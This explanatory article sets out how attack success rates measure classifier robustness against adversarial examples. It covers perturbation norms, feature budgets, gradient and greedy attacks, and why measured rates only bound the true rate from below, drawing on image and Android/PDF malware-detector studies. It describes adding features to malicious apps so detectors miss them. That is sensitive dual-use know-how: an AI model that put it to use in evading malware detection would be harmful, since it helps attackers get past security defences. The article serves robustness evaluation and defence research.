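# Attack success rate under a perturbation budget as a measure of classifier robustness

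## What is an attack success rate, and what is it meant to measure?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. The input may be a photograph and the label "truck", or a PDF file and "malicious", or a row in a bank's records and "will repay". Developers usually set aside inputs whose correct labels they know and judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of those inputs it labels correctly. Accuracy describes performance on inputs as they ordinarily arrive. If somebody alters the inputs to cause errors, a classifier with excellent accuracy may mislabel nearly all of them.

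The attack success rate is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels wrongly after an algorithm has altered each one within a fixed limit. The rate depends on both the classifier and the algorithm, though people who quote it generally want to know about the classifier alone. They tend to read a low rate as a sign of robustness, meaning that for most inputs no change within the limit would cause an error. However, the rate may also be low because the algorithm failed to find changes that would cause one.

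### Scores, boundaries and gradients

Most classifiers compute a score for every possible label and output the label with the highest score. With two labels, one score is enough. For example, a malware detector might compute a number g(x) for a file x and label the file legitimate if g(x) is negative and malicious otherwise. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two scores tie, or at which g(x) = 0. To evade the detector, an attacker has to change a malicious file so that it crosses this boundary but remains malicious.

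The gradient supplies a direction in which to push. To a classifier, an input is a list of numbers, its features. An image from MNIST, a much-used collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels and so 784 features. The gradient of a score with respect to the input is a list of the same length, in which each entry gives the rate at which the score rises as one pixel gets slightly brighter. (Training a neural network also uses gradients, but with respect to the network's internal weights, which the training then adjusts. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image.)

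Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear classifier to explain why tiny changes to an input can change a classifier's output so much. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the features, g(x) = w·x + b, so its gradient is the list of weights w, whatever the input. If the features are pixels and none may change by more than ε, an attacker raises the score most by moving every pixel by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative. With n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though ε stays the same.

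Suppose, for illustration, that n is 784, every weight has magnitude 0.05, and ε is 0.1 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Each pixel then adds only 0.005 to the score, but together they add 3.92. Random noise is a poor attack because the pixels' contributions mostly cancel. If the attacker tossed a coin to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel, the score would typically change by about 0.14, one twenty-eighth as much.

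Because neural networks are not linear, their gradients differ from one input to the next, and the gradient at an image reliably predicts the effect of only small changes to that image. Even so, a single step based on the gradient is often enough to cause a misclassification. When Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel of MNIST images by 0.25 in the direction given by the sign of the gradient, a maxout network (one type of neural network) misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, and a classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9%.

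### Adversarial examples

A perturbation is the change an attacker makes to an input, and the budget, written B, is the limit on allowed perturbations. A budget may cap the size of the change or the number of features that change. An adversarial example is an input changed within the budget that the classifier mislabels. For a budget that limits size, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) likewise defines x′ as an adversarial example for x if the distance between them is at most ε and the classifier mislabels x′.

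The budget has to be tight enough that the correct label stays the same. If an attacker changes a "3" into a "7", a classifier that labels it "7" has made no mistake. For images, researchers usually ensure this by keeping the change small. Carlini and colleagues point out that for malware, the size of the change matters less than whether the altered program still does its harm.

Attacks of this sort predate the name. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces them to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. In 2004, two groups of researchers showed that spammers could defeat linear spam filters. The modern literature starts in 2013, when two other groups independently used gradients to attack neural networks as well as simpler classifiers.

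*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), one of the 2013 papers, mainly studies attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files (the later year is when it was posted online). The features were counts of keywords in a file's internal structure. Because removing content tends to corrupt a PDF, the attacker could only add keywords, up to a fixed number. Biggio and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it raised a false alarm on 0.5% of legitimate files, and plotted the share of malicious files it missed against the number of keywords the attacker could add, from 0 to 50. The plot shows an attack success rate under a budget, though the paper doesn't call it that. Linear detectors missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions.

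The neural networks in the same experiment looked much more robust at first. Biggio and colleagues found that for most malicious files the network's score was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and the algorithm stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that drew the altered file toward known legitimate files, the algorithm evaded the networks far more often. The networks were the same in both runs, so their apparent robustness in the first run was due to the algorithm.

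The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a label of their choosing. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. In their best-known demonstration, a leading image classifier of the time labeled a series of slightly altered photographs "ostrich".

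In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues altered MNIST images by about 0.06 per pixel on average, in directions computed for the classifier under attack. The classifier's accuracy on these images was 0%. They also tested it with random noise about sixteen times as large. People could barely read the noisy digits, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. A classifier can therefore seem robust when tested with random noise and fragile when tested with a deliberate search.

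### What the attacker knows

Researchers sort attacks by how much the attacker is assumed to know about the classifier. In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and can therefore compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the system but can usually submit inputs and observe outputs. If the outputs include scores, the attacker can use them to estimate gradients by trial and error, but the search is harder if the outputs include only the final label. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between, such as when the attacker knows a network's architecture but not its weights.

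Biggio and colleagues also tested attackers who could not see inside the PDF detector. These attackers trained a substitute on 100 files that the real detector had labeled, altered files to evade the substitute, and then used those files against the real detector. They evaded it only slightly less often than attackers with full access. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that attackers have full knowledge. Security engineers have long held that a defense should not rely on the secrecy of its design. A classifier that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse is not true.

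An attacker's knowledge affects whether they find an allowed perturbation that changes the classifier's label for a given image. Whether such a perturbation exists depends only on the image, the classifier and the budget.

### The true rate and the measured rate

The quantity of interest is the true worst-case rate, written V(B). Draw an input x with correct label y at random from the inputs the classifier is meant to handle, and write f(x′) for the label the classifier gives to an altered version x′. Then

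V(B) = the probability that at least one x′ within budget B of x has f(x′) ≠ y.

In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) define essentially the same quantity in a different way. They start with the distance from each input to its nearest adversarial example, and they call how often that distance is at most ε the "adversarial frequency".

The "worst case" in V(B) refers to the perturbation. For each input, V(B) takes the most damaging change that the budget permits, and it then averages over inputs. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, distinguish this average from a stricter quantity, the worst loss over all inputs. If answers are counted only as right or wrong, the stricter quantity is of little use for comparing classifiers, since a single vulnerable input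 is enough to make a classifier fail. V(B) is more informative, but it does not identify the most vulnerable inputs. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, illustrate this with a hypothetical classifier that keeps 90% of its answers correct under attack. That figure does not show which inputs are easiest to attack, or how easy they are.

V(B) also differs from the chance that a random perturbation causes an error. Some researchers study that chance through probabilistic robustness, which *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines as the probability that a perturbation drawn from a given distribution fails to fool the classifier. If one allowed perturbation in a billion causes an error on an image, the image is almost perfectly safe by the probabilistic measure, but V(B) counts it as fully vulnerable, just like an image that is misclassified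 under half of all perturbations. Random testing would hardly ever find such a rare error. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials on a system that fails once in a billion have just under a 0.1% chance of producing any failures.

A tester cannot try every perturbation. If each of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit can stay the same or move one gray level up or down, there are 3 to the power of 784 candidates, a number with 375 digits. The tester instead runs a crafting algorithm, or attack, which examines a tiny fraction of the candidates and is designed to choose them well. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes the known attacks as attempts to solve the same maximization problem, which is to find the allowed perturbation with the greatest loss.

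The result is the measured success rate, written A(B). Given n test inputs and an attack that turns each input x into a candidate x′,

A(B) = (the number of test inputs for which x′ is within budget B and f(x′) ≠ y) / n.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor et al., 2025) defines the rate in this form and adds the attack's name to the symbol as a subscript. This is a good habit because each attack gives its own measured rate, even for the same classifier, inputs and budget.

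Many papers instead report robust accuracy, the share of all inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define its true value as the share of test images for which no successful perturbation exists. They explain that in practice researchers measure it by running several strong attacks and counting the images on which all of them fail. One of their networks correctly labels 94.78% of ordinary small photographs, but its robust accuracy is 0% when each color value may change by up to 8 steps out of 255. If the classifier labels every input correctly before the attack, robust accuracy is 100% minus the success rate. Otherwise, the relation depends on how one counts the inputs it already gets wrong.

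### Ten inputs

Suppose that a classifier will only ever receive ten inputs, and that it labels all ten correctly. Some perturbation within the budget would cause an error on seven of them, and none would on the other three. An attack finds a successful perturbation for three of the seven. Then V(B) is 70% and A(B) is 30%. The tester reports a robust accuracy of 70%, but the true figure is 30%.

The tester sees only that seven inputs survived. Four of them can be misclassified within the budget, but the attack missed the perturbations that would do it. The other three have no such perturbation. The attack's output is the same in both cases, so the tester can't tell them apart. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the true and measured quantities the classifier's "obscurity" to that attack. Here it is 40 percentage points.

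In practice, a classifier receives far more than ten inputs, and a tester can attack only a sample of them, which adds another source of error. Missed adversarial examples can only make the measured rate too low, but sampling can make it too high or too low, because the sample may by chance contain too many or too few vulnerable inputs. A larger sample reduces the sampling error but does not make up for a weak attack. On a million inputs in the same proportions as these ten, the same attack would still succeed on only 30%.

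## What does the budget allow, and which attacks count as successes?

V(B) and A(B) both depend on the budget B, which researchers set in several ways. Researchers also differ on which inputs to attack and which errors to count. Two papers can therefore correctly report different rates for the same attack on the same classifier.

### Four ways to measure a change

Write the perturbation as δ = x′ − x, a list with one entry for each feature. Researchers mostly measure its size in one of four ways:

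- ℓ0 is the number of entries that are not zero, so it counts the features that change.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the entries' absolute values.
- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, the ordinary straight-line distance.
- ℓ∞ is the largest absolute value among the entries.

Suppose an image has four pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. One attacker brightens the first pixel by 0.3, darkens the second by 0.4 and leaves the others alone. Another attacker brightens all four by 0.2.

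| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The second perturbation is the larger one by ℓ0 and ℓ1 but the smaller one by ℓ2 and ℓ∞. A size bound of ε = 0.3 in ℓ∞ allows only the second, and a feature budget of k = 2 allows only the first. (ℓ1 and ℓ2 belong to a family: for any p ≥ 1, ℓp is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute values raised to the power p. ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows.)

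Attacks also look different under different measures. According to *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), image attacks under an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit normally change every pixel slightly, which resembles blurring. Attacks under an ℓ1 limit change a few pixels a lot, which resembles scattered grains of salt and pepper.

A classifier may withstand changes to a few features but not small changes spread across many. Demontis and colleagues tested random forests, in which many decision trees vote on the label, each by checking conditions such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than some threshold. Random forests have no gradients, so they crafted the attacks against other classifiers. On handwritten 8s and 9s, small ℓ2 perturbations fooled the forests. One tree told an 8 from a 9 by checking whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack flipped its answer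 by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An ℓ2 attack changes almost every pixel, so it is likely to cross a threshold like this somewhere in every tree. On Android malware, where the attack worked under an ℓ1 limit and changed few features, the forests were much more robust. The two tasks differ in other ways too, but Demontis and colleagues attribute the difference in robustness to the number of features changed.

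### Limits on how many features change

A feature budget suits attackers who can change only a few features but can change each by any amount. For example, a sticker on a road sign covers a small share of the pixels in a photograph and can give them any color. The covered pixels also have to lie together, which a feature budget doesn't require. Demontis and colleagues describe how a tester can add this condition by giving every feature its own lower and upper limit, and freezing a pixel by setting both limits to its current value.

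In a table of loan applications, the columns might hold income, age and number of accounts. A single limit on the size of changes makes little sense for all three, because a change of 5 means something different in each. A limit on how many columns the attacker can falsify is easier to interpret.

Malware detectors often use binary features, such as whether an app requests access to the camera. Every change has size 1, so ℓ0 and ℓ1 both equal the number of features changed, which Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) call the Hamming distance in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*. ℓ∞ is useless here because a bound below 1 forbids every change and a bound of 1 allows all of them at once.

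Testers often allow only additions, as with the PDF files in the previous section. Attackers can make such additions to real apps. *More Is Never Less* (2026) cites a method that transplants code from other apps into malware. The method produced an evasive version of every malicious app in all four configurations its developers studied.

### Combining the two kinds of limit

A tester can also limit both the number of features and the size of each change, allowing at most k features to change by at most ε each. For the linear classifier in the previous section, changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 raised the score by 3.92. Changing only 78 pixels by 0.1 raises it by 0.39. To raise it by 3.92 with 78 pixels, the attacker would need to change each by about 1, from black to white. If the weights differ in size, the attacker does best by changing the k features with the largest weights.

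In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) found a similar trade-off in neural networks. For each image, they chose d of its n features at random and let the attack change only those. The attack was projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, n was 150,528 (three color values for each of 224 × 224 pixels). The success rate dropped significantly only when d was below about 10% of n.

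For every measure they tested except ℓ1, the success rate was essentially a function of one number,

ε × (d/n)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Under ℓ∞, q is 1, so an attacker who can change only a quarter of the features needs four times the ε to succeed as often. Under ℓ2, q is 2, so the same attacker needs only twice the ε.

The formula follows from a linear classifier. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can move the score by ε times the sum of the magnitudes of the available weights, and a random quarter of the features has about a quarter of that sum. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker can move the score by ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A random quarter of the features has about a quarter of the sum of squares, so after taking the square root, the score moves about half as far. Under an ℓ1 limit, the attacker does best by putting the whole budget on the feature with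 the largest weight, and no similarly simple rule predicts the largest weight in a random set. The measured ℓ1 results were less tidy, though Godfrey and colleagues suspect that the attack also worked poorly there.

Their attacker had to accept a random set of features. An attacker with a feature budget of the same size can choose the set, so it can always do at least as well.

An ℓ1 budget caps the total change to an image but lets an attacker concentrate it on a few pixels. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) kept that total fixed and added a cap on the change to any single color value. The paper tested three attacks on six ordinary image classifiers. In each of the 18 combinations, some cap of at most 32 steps out of 255 preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate, and the median was 97%. For example, one attack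 on an ImageNet classifier succeeded on 89.03% of images without the added cap and on 84.99% with a cap of 4 steps.

The capped attacks spread the change more widely. To measure this, Shirian and colleagues divide the square of ℓ1 by the square of ℓ2, which gives roughly the number of features that carry the change. This ratio is 1.96 and 4 for the two perturbations in the table above. At the selected caps, the median ratio nearly tripled, and the largest single change fell by a median of 80%. The attacks mostly didn't need the large changes that their budget allowed.

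The result does not hold for two of the networks, which had been trained to withstand ℓ∞ perturbations. One of the attacks lost more than 5% of its success against them under every cap tested.

The success rate also depends on how the tester enforces the cap. On a classifier of CIFAR-10 images (small photographs in ten categories), Shirian and colleagues compared searching under a cap of 16 steps with searching freely and trimming the finished perturbation to fit. One attack succeeded on 92.21% of images when the cap applied during the search and on 46.72% with trimming. For another, the figures were 91.94% and 3.83%. Both methods stay within the same budget, but trimming removes part of the perturbation without letting the attack compensate elsewhere.

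In one case the cap raised the measured attack success rate from 63.50% to 78.75%. A cap cannot raise the true rate, because every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it. The uncapped search had missed perturbations that the capped search found.

### Twenty additions to an Android app

*Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016), an early study of neural networks that detect malware, shows how a tester sets a feature budget. It used DREBIN, a dataset of 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious Android apps. DREBIN describes each app by 545,333 binary features, such as the permissions it requests, the sensitive functions it calls and the web addresses in its code.

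Grosse and colleagues let the attacker add features but not remove them. The added features had to come from the app's manifest, a file that declares the app's components, permissions and hardware needs. Adding a feature there takes one extra line and does not interfere with what the app does. About 234,000 features met this restriction.

The budget k was set to 20 added features so that an altered app would not have a conspicuous number of features in total. The average malicious app in DREBIN has 62 features, and three quarters have 83 or fewer. With 20 additions, an average one has 82.

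There are about 10^89 ways to choose 20 features from 234,000, so the attack cannot try them all. It uses a greedy algorithm, which takes whichever single addition looks best at the moment and never takes one back:

1. Start with the features of the original app.
2. If the network labels the app benign, stop and report success. If the app already has 20 additions, stop and report failure.
3. Compute the gradient of the network's "benign" score with respect to every feature.
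4. Among the manifest features that the app lacks, find the one with the largest derivative.
5. If that derivative is zero or negative, give up.
6. Otherwise add the feature and go back to step 2.

The rule in step 5 relies on the gradient, which predicts the effect of small changes, but a binary feature can only jump from 0 to 1. So even if the attack fails, some set of 20 additions might still work.

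Grosse and colleagues trained networks with one to four hidden layers and varied the share of malware in the training batches. Across 35 combinations, the attack's success rate ranged from 35.31% to 84.05%. (Their text gives the minimum as 50%, but their table lists three lower rates.) The attack succeeded least often against a network with hidden layers of 200 and 10 neurons, where it used 17.8 additions on average. It succeeded most often against one with two hidden layers of 10 neurons each, where it used an average of 11.5. The training mix also mattered, since this second design had a rate of 84.05% when half of each batch was malware but only 55.88% when the share was 40%.

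They also trained networks on manifest features alone, hoping that fewer features would limit the attacker's options. In the worst case, the success rate rose from about 62% to 99%. The limit was still 20 additions, but the attacker could now add any feature the network used.

### Which inputs are in the count

Grosse and colleagues attacked only malicious apps, reasoning that an honest developer would not want to make a benign app look malicious. They also left out malware that the network had missed before the attack. Shirian and colleagues likewise counted only images that the classifier had labeled correctly.

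Other researchers count every input, as V(B) and A(B) do. The success rate then includes the classifier's ordinary errors, because leaving an input unchanged is always within the budget. Godfrey and colleagues count this way. Their ImageNet classifier was right on about 73% of unaltered images, so the attack's "success rate" starts at roughly 27% before any image is altered.

Results from a 2025 competition for Android malware detectors show how much the choice matters. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, describe the winning detector, which passes each app through a sequence of neural networks. The test set held 1,250 malicious apps. The detector caught 979 of them before the attack, and 249 after an attack that could change up to 100 features of each. Assume that every app it missed at first, it also missed afterwards. Then the same attack has two success rates:

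- Of all 1,250 malicious apps, 1,001 escaped detection, which is 80.1%.
- Of the 979 apps that the detector had caught, 730 escaped, which is 74.6%.

If a classifier mislabels a share e of the unaltered inputs and the attack succeeds on a share s of the rest, the success rate over all inputs, counting those already mislabeled as successes, is e + (1 − e)s. This rate is close to s when the classifier makes few ordinary errors, and far above s when it makes many but the attack is weak.

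The choice can also change which of two classifiers looks more robust. In another experiment, Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues allowed 25 changes and compared a single network with a sequence of networks. Over all malware, the success rate was 62.3% against the single network and 62.9% against the sequence. Over only the malware that each classifier had caught before the attack, the rates were 55.3% and 54.9%, which reverses the order, though both gaps are small.

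### Which errors count

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the wrong label that the attacker chose, as when Szegedy and colleagues made a network label images of other things as ostriches. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so within the same budget the true targeted rate cannot exceed the true untargeted rate, and the two are equal when there are only two labels.

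An attack's success rate also depends on how readily the detector raises an alarm. No attack succeeds against a detector that labels every app malicious, but such a detector is useless. Demontis and colleagues therefore set each detector's threshold so that it raised a false alarm on 0.5% of legitimate apps, as Biggio and colleagues had done for PDF files. The 2025 competition excluded any detector that flagged more than 1% of benign apps. One network that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues trained still caught 47.04% of malware after 25 changes, compared with 43.28% for the winning detector, but it exceeded the limit by flagging 1.70% of benign apps.

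Grosse and colleagues did not hold the false-alarm rate fixed. The three networks with attack success rates below 50% wrongly flagged between 5.8% and 6.9% of benign apps, which is high for their experiment. This may partly explain why they were harder to evade, but not fully, because the network with the highest attack success rate, 84.05%, wrongly flagged 5.1%.

Some systems can decline to label an input. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi study malware detectors paired with a second program that looks for signs of tampering. If the detector labels an app benign but the second program flags it, the system either treats the app as malicious or sets it aside for further analysis. An attack has to get past both programs to succeed. Attacks designed without knowledge of the second program often fail for that reason alone, so they are little evidence of how well the system would resist an attacker who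 knew about it.

A tester must also decide whether altering a list of features counts as a success, or whether the attacker has to produce a working app. ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition* had a separate track for each. With up to 100 features changed, the DeepTrust detector caught 19.92% of malware when the attack edited the feature lists and 77.68% when it edited the apps. Part of this gap is because the attackers who edited feature lists could see the detector's scores, whereas those who edited apps had no knowledge of the detector or its features.

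### Robustness curves

A success rate at a single budget can mislead even when everyone agrees on which attacks count as successes. The table, based on results from Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, gives the share of malware that three detectors in the competition caught as the feature budget grew. The DREBIN detector is a linear classifier published with the dataset, and Sec-SVM is a variant that spreads its weights more evenly across features.

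| Detector | k = 0 | k = 25 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.32% | 43.28% | 33.84% | 19.92% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.36% | 14.96% | 10.64% | 5.44% |
| DREBIN | 77.28% | 0.48% | 0.08% | 0.00% |

Without an attack, the three detectors perform almost equally well. With 25 changes, DeepTrust catches over 40% of the malware, while the DREBIN detector catches almost none.

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against budget size. (Demontis and colleagues plot errors instead, for 0 to 30 added features, and call the result a security evaluation curve.) The curve starts at the classifier's ordinary accuracy, where the budget is zero. The true curve can only fall or stay level from there, since a larger budget allows everything that a smaller one does. A measured curve may rise in places if the attack searches better at some budgets than at others.

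Cinà and colleagues recommend such curves because the success rate is so sensitive to the choice of ε. In an example from Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, a malware detector seems fairly robust under a small budget but weak under a larger one. Their attack succeeded against this detector, the most robust they tested, 36.34% of the time with fewer than 10 changed features, 89.79% with up to 50, and 94.56% with no limit.

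Some researchers summarize the curve as a single number, the area under it. Cinà and colleagues warn against using this area to compare classifiers that differ in ordinary accuracy, because it also depends on where the curve starts. If two curves cross, the ranking of the classifiers depends on the budget.

A fixed-budget attack searches for a perturbation within a given ε that causes an error, so the tester has to run it again for each point on the curve of success rate against ε. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error on each input. The tester can then plot the whole curve from one run by counting how many of these perturbations are no larger than each ε.

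Bastani and colleagues also base their two proposed statistics on the smallest perturbation. The first is the adversarial frequency from the previous section, the probability that an input's ℓ∞ distance ρ to the nearest point with a different label is at most ε. It differs from V(B) only in how it treats ordinary errors. It compares the label of the altered input with the label the classifier gave the original, whether or not that label was correct. If a classifier labels a handwritten "3" as an "8", and still does so after every allowed change, the input counts as a failure in V(B) but not in the adversarial frequency. The adversarial frequency can therefore be lower than V(B) but never higher.

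Their second statistic, the adversarial severity, is the average of ρ over the inputs for which ρ is at most ε. Suppose ε is 20 steps out of 255 and a classifier labels five test images correctly. For three of them, the smallest perturbations that cause an error are 2, 6 and 10 steps, and for the other two they are larger than 20. The adversarial frequency is 60% and the severity is 6 steps. If the three distances were 18, 19 and 20 instead, the frequency would still be 60%, but the severity would be 19 steps. Despite the name, a smaller severity is worse, because smaller changes are enough to cause errors. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important in most cases, and use severity to tell apart classifiers with similar frequencies.

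## Why is the measured rate a lower bound, and when is it exact?

One adversarial example shows that an input is vulnerable, but showing that an input is safe requires ruling out every perturbation in the budget, and most attacks rule out almost none. The measured rate can therefore be lower than the true rate but not higher, provided that every success is genuine.

### The proof

Take a fixed set of n test inputs. For input i, let v_i be 1 if at least one adversarial example exists within budget B, and 0 if none does. Let a_i be 1 if the attack finds one, and 0 if it doesn't. When a_i is 1, the altered input that the attack produced is itself an adversarial example, so v_i must be 1 too. When a_i is 0, v_i can be either 0 or 1. In both cases a_i ≤ v_i, and averaging over the inputs gives

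A(B) = (a_1 + … + a_n) / n ≤ (v_1 + … + v_n) / n.

The right-hand side is the true rate on these n inputs, which differs from V(B) only by sampling error.

The proof does not depend on how the attack works, so even random guessing or an attack without access to the classifier's internals gives a valid lower bound. A tester can also pool several attacks and count an input as vulnerable if any of them succeeds on it. The pooled rate is still a lower bound, and it is at least as high as the highest rate from any single attack.

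If an attack runs out of steps without finding an adversarial example, the tester learns nothing about whether one exists (Mu and Lim, 2025, *Get Global Guarantees*). Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) distinguishes auditing, which searches for adversarial examples, from verification, which tries to prove that there are none. Verification can provide proof when an audit finds nothing, but it takes far more computation.

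The inequality does not limit how far the measured rate can fall below the true rate. If an attack misses a share m of the vulnerable inputs, then A(B) = (1 − m)V(B). In the earlier example with ten inputs, m was 4/7, so a true rate of 70% was measured as 30%. A tester who knows A(B) but not m can conclude only that the true rate on the test inputs is between A(B) and 100%. Goodfellow and colleagues measured a rate of 89.4% against a maxout network, so the true rate could be at most 10.6 percentage points higher. Grosse and colleagues measured 35.31% against one of their malware detectors, so the true rate there could be almost 65 percentage points higher.

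Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, define a "perfect attack oracle" as a procedure that either returns an adversarial example or correctly reports that none exists. With such an oracle, m would be 0. They add that building one is generally intractable even for simple budgets, and that practical attacks such as projected gradient descent can miss adversarial examples. Because what a failed attack shows depends on the search used, *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a paper on attacks that paraphrase text, recommends reporting failed attacks together with the search procedure.

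### Distances

A similar inequality holds for distances. Let ρ be an input's minimum perturbation, the smallest distance at which an adversarial example exists. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance d, then d ≥ ρ. If the attack finds nothing, the tester can set d to infinity and the inequality still holds.

Testers often average perturbation sizes only over the inputs on which the attack succeeded, which can make the average too low. Suppose two images have minimum perturbations of 2 and 20 steps, and an attack finds an adversarial example at 3 steps for the first image and none for the second. The average over successes is 3 steps, but the true average minimum is 11. Omitting the second image lowers the reported average, even though the attack overestimated the distance for the first.

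The adversarial severity that Bastani and colleagues proposed can be wrong in the same way. In the earlier example, three of five images had minimum perturbations of 2, 6 and 10 steps, which gave a frequency of 60% and a severity of 6 steps. An attack that found perturbations of 3 and 7 steps for the first two images and none within the budget for the third would give a frequency of 40% and a severity of 5 steps. The classifier would look more robust than it is by frequency, but less robust by severity.

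### Larger budgets can give lower rates

V(B) cannot fall as the budget grows, but the measured rate can, because changing the budget also changes which perturbations the attack tries. Suppose a classifier has a single input feature, which starts at 0, and errs only when that feature is between 0.1 and 0.2. An attack that always raises the feature by the full ε succeeds at ε = 0.15 but fails at ε = 0.3, where it moves the feature past that range.

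Shirian and colleagues ran into this problem in the case described earlier, where capping the change to each color value raised an attack's success rate. To see how much extra searching would help in a similar case, they attacked a different classifier on 700 ImageNet images, up to five times per image with different random seeds. After one run, the attack succeeded on 88.71% of images without a cap and 92.71% with a cap of 64 steps out of 255. When they kept the highest-loss result from five runs for each image, the rates were 92.43% and 94.43%, so the gap shrank from 4 points to 2.

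Combining the results of both searches gives a higher lower bound for the uncapped rate. After five runs, the attack had succeeded on 643 images both with and without the cap, on 18 only with the cap, and on 4 only without it. It had failed on the other 35 in both conditions. A perturbation that respects the cap also fits the uncapped budget, so the 18 images are vulnerable under that budget too. At least 643 + 18 + 4 = 665 of the 700 images are therefore vulnerable without the cap, or 95.0%, compared with the 92.43% that the uncapped search found. The 4 images can be added to the capped total only if their perturbations happen to respect the cap.

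A tester can also carry successes at smaller budgets over to larger ones along a whole robustness curve. If the success rate on the same inputs falls as the budget grows, the attack missed at least one successful perturbation at the larger budget.

### How a search can miss a two-feature change

Even a tiny search space can hide an adversarial example. Suppose a malware detector uses three binary features, a, b and c, and computes the score

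1 − 0.6a − 0.1b − 0.1c − max(0, b + c − 1).

A positive score means "malware". All three features start at 0, and the attacker may add two of them, so k = 2. The last term is 0 unless b and c are both present, in which case it lowers the score by 1. A neural network could learn such a term if b and c appeared together almost exclusively in legitimate apps. The attacker has seven options:

| Features added | Score | Label |
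|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | malware |
| a | 0.4 | malware |
| b | 0.9 | malware |
| c | 0.9 | malware |
| a and b | 0.3 | malware |
| a and c | 0.3 | malware |
| b and c | −0.2 | benign |

The greedy algorithm of the previous section adds a first because a lowers the score the most. It then adds b (c would do equally well), which brings the score to 0.3 and uses up the budget. It stops and reports a failure, although adding b and c instead would have evaded the detector.

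The gradient at the start is (−0.6, −0.1, −0.1). The last term of the score adds nothing to it, because b + c − 1 is close to −1 near the start and the term is flat there. Computing the exact effect of each single addition would not help the attacker either, since b and c each lower the score by only 0.1 on their own. The attacker can find the interaction only by testing both together. Testing every pair is easy with three features, but the 234,000 manifest features in the study by Grosse and colleagues form about 27 billion pairs.

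If every malicious app in a test set were like this one, the greedy attack would have a success rate of 0% and the true rate would be 100%. With k = 3, the attack would also add c and reach −0.8, finding an adversarial example with three changes when the minimum perturbation is two.

### When effects simply add up

The greedy algorithm failed because the effect of adding b depends on whether c is present. In a linear classifier, by contrast, changing feature j by δ_j changes the score by w_j × δ_j, whatever happens to the other features.

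An attacker who can change up to k features can therefore calculate how far each feature could push the score in the desired direction, and change the k features that could push it furthest. No other choice is better, because every other feature has an equal or smaller effect. If these changes don't move the input across the decision boundary, no others within the budget will. A failed attack then proves that the input is safe within the budget, so the measured rate equals the true rate on the test inputs.

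Now suppose that each of the k features can change by at most ε. Ignoring limits on feature values, the largest possible change in the score is

ε × (the sum of the k largest absolute weights).

For example, if the weights are 0.9, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, ε is 0.2 and k is 2, the attacker can raise the score by 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.28. Limits on feature values can affect which features the attacker should change. If the features are pixels with a maximum of 1 and the first is at 0.95, raising it to 1 adds only 0.045 to the score. Raising the second pixel adds 0.10 and lowering the third adds 0.08, assuming both have room to move, so these two are now the best choice. The attack is still exact as long as it ranks features by how much changing each one can raise the score, instead of by weight.

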